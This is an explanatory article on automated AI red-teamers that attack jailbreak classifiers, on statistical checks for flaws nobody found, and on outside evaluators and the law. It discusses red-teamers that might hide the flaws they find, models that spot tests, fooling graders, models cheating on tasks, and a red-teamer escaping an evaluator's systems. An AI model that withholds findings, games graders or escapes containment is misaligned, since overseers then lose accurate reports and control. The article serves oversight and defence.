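Anthropic used Anvil to improve the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. It measured how many requests Anvil had to send before half of its sessions produced a serious leak. Between an early classifier and the current one, the number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. A library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before, cut the time for such a test from about a day to three hours.

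The success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that it changed other defences during the same period, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to Anvil. This drop is still better evidence than a higher score against Anvil, because the attacks came from other people rather than from Anvil itself.

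Anthropic has published less about repairs to the biological classifiers, where a failure could do the most harm. Anvil found severe jailbreaks for all three generations, so the later versions were still vulnerable. If outsiders had a system like Anvil, Anthropic's 2025 argument that universal jailbreaks are hard to find would be much weaker.

Attackers can't simply build a system like Anvil from Claude as Anthropic sells it. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards for Anvil's attacking model, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, most at the first request. Attackers would need a capable model without such safeguards. Anthropic also found that Anvil usually succeeds more often with a stronger Claude model. If the same holds for other companies' models, each stronger open model will narrow Anthropic's lead over attackers.

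Anthropic appears to have kept the bounty. Its October roadmap still lists bug bounties among the protections for its most capable models, although that passage dates from February. A bounty is worth keeping because the people who take part can help check the AI.

### How people can check a red-teamer better than they are

Finding a jailbreak is much harder than confirming one. A developer can have someone who did not work on the AI red-teamer repeat each attack from a fresh start, then ask a specialist whether the model's answer is correct and dangerous. If the AI reports hundreds of flaws, the specialist can check a random sample. If all 60 sampled reports are genuine, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the share of false reports.

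The specialist matters because an AI red-teamer that tries to get a high score may learn to fool the grader, as some people did in Anthropic's 2025 bounty. A group of AI graders can catch some of the errors. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests, then had three models judge every apparent success again and decide by majority vote. But graders with similar training may all accept the same fluent, wrong answer, so people still need to check a sample of their decisions.

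Reproduction only tests the flaws that the AI reports. To estimate how many it misses, the developer can plant flaws. For example, it could train a copy of a classifier without any examples of one forbidden topic and see whether the AI red-teamer finds the gap. If the AI finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If it has also found 40 natural flaws, there are probably about 44 in total, though based on the same interval the total could be anywhere from 41 to 59. Even if it finds all 20 planted flaws, it could still be missing up to 14% of flaws like these.

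Researchers already test auditing tools in this way. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours. It also describes a study of when red-teamers who see only a classifier's outputs would miss a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone creates deliberately, in this case by tampering with the training data. If red-teamers cannot find some backdoors from the outputs alone, a developer also has to inspect the training data.

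Planted flaws are useful only if they resemble natural ones. People tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, and an AI may find those more easily than others. The AI may also recognise a planted flaw as a test. In an Anthropic experiment with deliberate weaknesses, four recent Claude models mentioned suspecting a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

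A developer can also use attackers from several model families. Anvil is built from Claude and attacks Claude, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes. If Claude tends to overlook some way of asking for dangerous help, both Anvil and the classifiers could miss it. Two AI red-teamers that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones.

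Using another company's model as the attacker would work well only if that company cooperated, since a strong model will usually refuse the task unless its developer removes its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent in 2025 when they assessed each other's models. Government testers can also contribute. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers built automated systems that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve its defences.

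People remain useful for finding kinds of attack that the AI rarely tries. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the biological attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil had both used 30 of them, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. People tried more kinds of attack, though Anvil's attacks were more severe. The strategies only people used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those only Anvil used, and Anvil also scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. Still, without human red-teamers, a developer would have missed a third of the strategies. It might have done best to give those 18 to Anvil and see how far Anvil could develop them.

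Attacks on a classifier can't reveal places where the classifier is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company ran those chats without its biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months. People who know how the company's systems fit together should look for such gaps, and the developer can plant a few to see whether anyone notices.

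### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

When people and an AI search the same system separately, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

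Suppose that people find 12 flaws in a safeguard, the AI finds 40, and 10 of these are the same. The AI found 10 of the people's 12, or 83%. If it also found 83% of all the flaws, the total is 40 / 0.83, or 48. In general:

estimated total = (flaws people found × flaws the AI found) / flaws both found

Here, the estimated total is 12 × 40 / 10 = 48 flaws. The two sides together know of 12 + 40 − 10 = 42, so about six remain unknown.

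With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap:

| Flaws both sides found | Known flaws | Estimated total | Estimated unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 11 | 41 | 44 | 3 |
| 10 | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| 8 | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| 6 | 46 | 80 | 34 |

A developer therefore needs a clear rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw, and needs it before the search begins. If the judges treat two of the ten matches as different flaws, the estimate of unknown flaws rises from 6 to 16.

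The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, or at least that a flaw that is hard for people is no harder than average for the AI. Some flaws are probably hard for both, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a safeguard has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. People find 40% of the easy flaws and 4% of the hard ones, while the AI finds 80% and 8%. People then find 22 flaws and the AI finds 44, with about 16 in common. The estimate is 60, although the true number is 100, because both sides mostly find the same easy flaws and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

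In the extreme case, neither side can find the hard flaws. If the first example had 50 more of these flaws, people would still find 12 and the AI 40, and the estimate would still be 48 when the true number was 98.

The estimate can also be too high if people and the AI are good at different things, because their findings then overlap less. This error is safer, since it leads the developer to search longer than necessary. So although a low estimate is a poor reason to stop searching, a high one is a good reason to continue.

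People used 48 strategies, Anvil used 36, and 30 were the same, which gives an estimate of about 58 in total. With 54 known, only about four would be missing. The estimate is probably too low. If researchers gave Anvil ideas they had learned from people, some of the overlap came from copying. The counts also come from samples of the attacks, which Claude grouped into strategies, and a different grouping would change all three numbers.

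### A red-teamer that withholds what it finds

All these checks become harder if the AI red-teamer finds flaws and deliberately hides them. It might do so because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour, because someone tampered with it, or because it favours the model it is testing, which may be a close relative. No one has reported Anvil doing this, but Anthropic's blog summarises a 2025 study in which AI models could underperform on machine-learning research without simple AI monitors detecting it.

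The developer can make it harder for an AI red-teamer to withhold flaws by storing every attack and reply and having a separate program grade them all, rather than relying on the AI's own report. The AI could then hide a flaw only by never triggering it. The developer can look for this by comparing the AI with an older or weaker version of itself. If the weaker version finds a serious flaw that the stronger one misses, the developer should find out why.

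Human results can also reveal that the AI is withholding flaws. Suppose a safeguard has 80 flaws, and the AI finds 72 but reports only 36 of them, chosen at random. It recognises planted flaws as tests and reports every one it finds, so its detection rate appears to be 90%. Using that rate, the developer would estimate that there are 36 / 0.9 = 40 flaws in total. But if people have independently found 20 flaws, the AI will have reported only about nine of those. Capture-recapture then gives 20 × 36 / 9 = 80, the true number, and the difference between the two estimates is a sign that something is wrong.

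This fails if the AI knows or can guess what people have found. It could report the 18 flaws it found that people also found, add 18 others and withhold the rest. The estimate would then be 20 × 36 / 18 = 40, which would agree with the planted flaws. A developer should therefore keep some human results away from the AI red-teamer, and out of its training data, until the AI has finished its own search. The developer would lose some of the benefit of teaching it everything the bounty hunters know.

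## July to December 2026: outside evaluators as a check

Anthropic built Anvil, trained the classifiers that Anvil attacked, and decided how severe each jailbreak was. OpenAI was in much the same position with GPT-Red. A developer in this position wants to find flaws, but it also wants to release its model, so it has a reason to judge the flaws mild. An outside evaluator can offer an independent judgement, a comparison with other companies' models, and a result that the developer cannot withhold.

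Outside checks in late 2026 ranged from public rankings to teams working in the developers' offices. The rankings compared companies openly but relied on weaker attacks, while the teams had better access but less freedom to publish.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published a ranking of how well frontier models resist jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public, which software could combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested each model on 1,000 random combinations and 500 more that one experienced red-teamer chose.

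The 360 test questions covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers tried each attack on a few questions first and used the full set only for attacks that did well. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
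|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Customers can't learn from this comparison whether a rival's safeguards are better, and it can also give a mixed picture of progress. For example, expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

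An attacker who fails on one model can try another, so if all four models were equally useful to a criminal, finding a jailbreak would cost about $58 however much Anthropic and OpenAI spent on their safeguards. The models may not be equally useful, and FAR.AI did not measure how much their answers would help a real attacker.

The two clean results are weaker than they look. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate. With more than 100 million possible combinations, 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. And $14,200 is less than half of the $35,000 that Anthropic's bug bounty pays for a single universal jailbreak, so the bound does not rule out a profitable search.

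Grading errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of questions to score above 75%. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, a jailbreak that worked on every question would score only about 67%. The errors must have been uneven, since the researchers found universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published number, at least for the weaker models.

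### Whether outside tests are weaker than inside attackers

FAR.AI found nothing on Claude Fable 5. Anvil found severe jailbreaks for all three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, but the two tests differed in almost every way.

| | FAR.AI | Anvil's biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whole models, reached as a customer would reach them | Three generations of classifiers |
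| Questions | 360 in five fields | Eight bounty questions |
| Attacks | Fixed in advance | Adapted to the replies over 24 to 48 hours |
| Success | Works on more than 75% of the questions in a field | Matches or beats the best human result on a question |

So the results do not contradict each other. An attack that gets a severe answer to one question may fail on most others, in which case FAR.AI would not count it. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a particular model because they were too expensive to run on so many questions. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard can therefore reveal that a model is badly defended, but it can't show how a well-defended one would do against an AI red-teamer.

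Outsiders can do much better with more access. In 2025, Anthropic gave American and British government testers early versions of its classifiers, the classifiers' scores, internal documents and models without safeguards. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just fix the flaw. UK AISI's automated attack of February 2026 also defeated the classifiers. The leaderboard's weakness against strong safeguards therefore seems to come from its budget and method, not from FAR.AI's status as an outsider.

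### Governments, competitions and a public tracker

The American and British institutes published their first joint test of a model in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software, and that jailbreaks got it to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. Davies later said that his team at UK AISI had broken every system it tested. Government testers also have expertise in intelligence and national security that few companies can match.

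However, the companies take part voluntarily, and the public may hear about a flaw mainly from the developer. For example, the account of the 2025 classifier tests above comes from Anthropic. A developer that describes its own flaws can choose which to mention and when.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. It also helped analyse the 2025 prompt-injection competition that OpenAI later used as a human baseline for GPT-Red. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke all 13 models and that more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

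CAISI also stresses that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator comparing companies could therefore look for attacks on the best-defended model, then try them on the rest. A developer can do this only if it is willing to attack its rivals' products. CAISI is a more neutral organiser, although several developers helped produce the paper.

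Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, also publishes a continuing record of test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

| Model, tested in November 2026 | Chemical safeguards broken in one attempt | Biological safeguards broken in one attempt | Runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks |
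|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. It has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

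In one set of the tracker's figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million attack messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages worked. If every message had that chance independently, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. In fact, only 1,179 people (26%) ever succeeded. Either most people gave up early or a skilled minority achieved most of the successes. Either way, the average is weak evidence of how well a determined expert would do, and even weaker evidence for an AI red-teamer.

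### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can examine training, internal tests and staff decisions that outsiders never see. OpenAI tried this on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review the company's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

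On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

The first outside evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

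Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, while Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement.

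Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to removals they can challenge.

OpenAI announced its own first phase on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Reported terms |
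|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

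Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report. Transluce can publicly list the requests OpenAI refused, so the public will know where its access fell short, though perhaps not what the assessment missed as a result.

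Critics called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

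thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That gap is serious for a company that missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators reading only models and test results would not find out who had received a warning and ignored it.

None of the announced work would settle the doubts about AI red-teamers either. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on GPT-Red or resistance to customers' jailbreaks. At Anthropic, SecureBio's work is the closest to the subject, but it is reviewing a report from August, before Anthropic announced Anvil's result in October. METR's team might be able to compare Anvil's jailbreaks with the bounty's if it widened its work beyond alignment risk.

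### What each arrangement delivers

| Arrangement | Independent judgement | Comparison across companies | Result the developer cannot withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition analysed with CAISI | Mostly, though developers took part | Yes | Probably |
| American and British government tests | Yes | Possible where several companies agree | Not always |
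| METR at Anthropic | Yes, though Anthropic chose it | No | Yes, except for narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, though Anthropic chose it | No | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Doubtful, because of its other business with Anthropic | No | Limited publication rights so far |
| OpenAI's November pilots | Partly, because OpenAI controls access | No | Only in part |

The arrangements that deliver all three give evaluators the least access, partly because a company will not show its secrets to someone who can publish anything. Of the embedded evaluators that the two companies have named, only METR works with both, so it is in the best position to compare them from the inside, but it would need both companies' permission to publish the comparison.

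### Which checks the law requires

Most of these arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state for each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved. But the act does not require them to hire any, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

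Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for evaluators and find nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but the code is one way to meet the binding duties that the EU's AI Act sets for these models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

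OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the non-binding White House accord of 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The pledge influenced OpenAI, which cited it when announcing the November pilots, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the six companies can give evaluators very different amounts of access and still meet the pledge, and no regulator will decide which of them did enough.

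On 30 November, Amodei proposed replacing voluntary checks with legally required ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests, and that evaluators would have the same access as employees. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Anthropic has also promised to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators. It is to cover who funds the evaluators, what they may see and how to protect their independence, all of which current arrangements leave to each company.

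### What outside checks cost

Developers object to outside evaluators mainly because the details that reveal a model's risks, such as how the company trained it, can also be the company's most valuable secrets. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets cooling-off periods and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Such rules protect a company's secrets without hiding flaws, so they seem easier to justify than control over what evaluators publish.

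Secrecy rules can also frighten the people evaluators most need to hear from. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

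Independent researchers face a different difficulty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes confidentiality agreements that stop people from publishing jailbreaks, and usage rules that can make even looking for them risky. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. He knows the problem from experience, but FAR.AI's ranking includes companies from the industry it works with.

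Funding also creates conflicts of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which also cites an open letter from evaluators opposing such ties.

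Anthropic itself says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they examine. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice to decide whether a model is released, though its findings may still be useful. Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, not payment. This removes one conflict of interest, but makes Transluce dependent on donors and limits how many people it can send.

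Small teams struggle to review all the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days on site after the Hugging Face attack. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Evaluators would have the same problem with an AI red-teamer that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, unless they could check a random sample by hand.

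Computing power also limits outside evaluators. A non-profit could hardly afford to repeat OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If the developer pays for the computing, it can also decide how hard the evaluator searches. To prevent this, they could agree on a budget before testing starts and publish it with the result.

Thorough checks also take longer than companies usually wait. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months apart. An assessment that long is useful for judging how a company tests its models, but using it to decide on a single release would delay that release. Amodei's proposed law would help by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. A six-week assessment would fit into that period, but not into the 14-day wait that Anthropic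 plans to try voluntarily.

Finally, each added tester is another place where something can go wrong. Mistakes at outside testing firms contributed to several of the 2026 incidents in which models reached real systems. A developer that sends a dangerous model to an outside evaluator has to check the evaluator's isolation as carefully as its own, which adds to the delay.

### Giving evaluators the developer's AI red-teamer

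The main weakness of tests like FAR.AI's is that their attacks don't adapt. An evaluator with Anvil or GPT-Red could avoid this weakness. It could also run the same attacker against several companies' models to find out whether one company's safeguards work only against its own attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, when each tested the other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that both switched off some outer safeguards for the tests. A neutral evaluator would have less reason than a rival to exaggerate or hide what it found.

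The greatest danger in giving outside evaluators copies of the AI red-teamer is theft. Suppose, as an invented example, that the developer's copy has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, and that copies held by three evaluators with weaker security have a 5% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 2% to 16%. An AI red-teamer could also break out of an evaluator's systems.

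Evaluators can use the AI red-teamer on the developer's computers instead of getting their own copy, as long as they choose the questions, the target and the budget, see every attempt and judge the results themselves. Anthropic's work with the government testers shows that a developer can share sensitive tools with outsiders it trusts. Keeping the tool on the developer's computers adds little risk of theft, but the developer has to provide the computing and could still tamper with the tool. Evaluators can guard against tampering by planting a few flaws that the developer doesn't know about and checking whether the tool finds them.

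Comparing companies this way is harder, because OpenAI is unlikely to let Anvil attack its unreleased models from Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic would object to GPT-Red for similar reasons. A government institute could keep both attackers on an isolated system and use them to test each company's models. That would give the fairest comparison, but it would also make the institute a very attractive target for spies.

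The evaluator should still keep its own attacker, because a developer such as Anthropic may already have fixed every weakness Anvil finds. Even a weaker attacker is useful if it finds attacks that Anvil misses.
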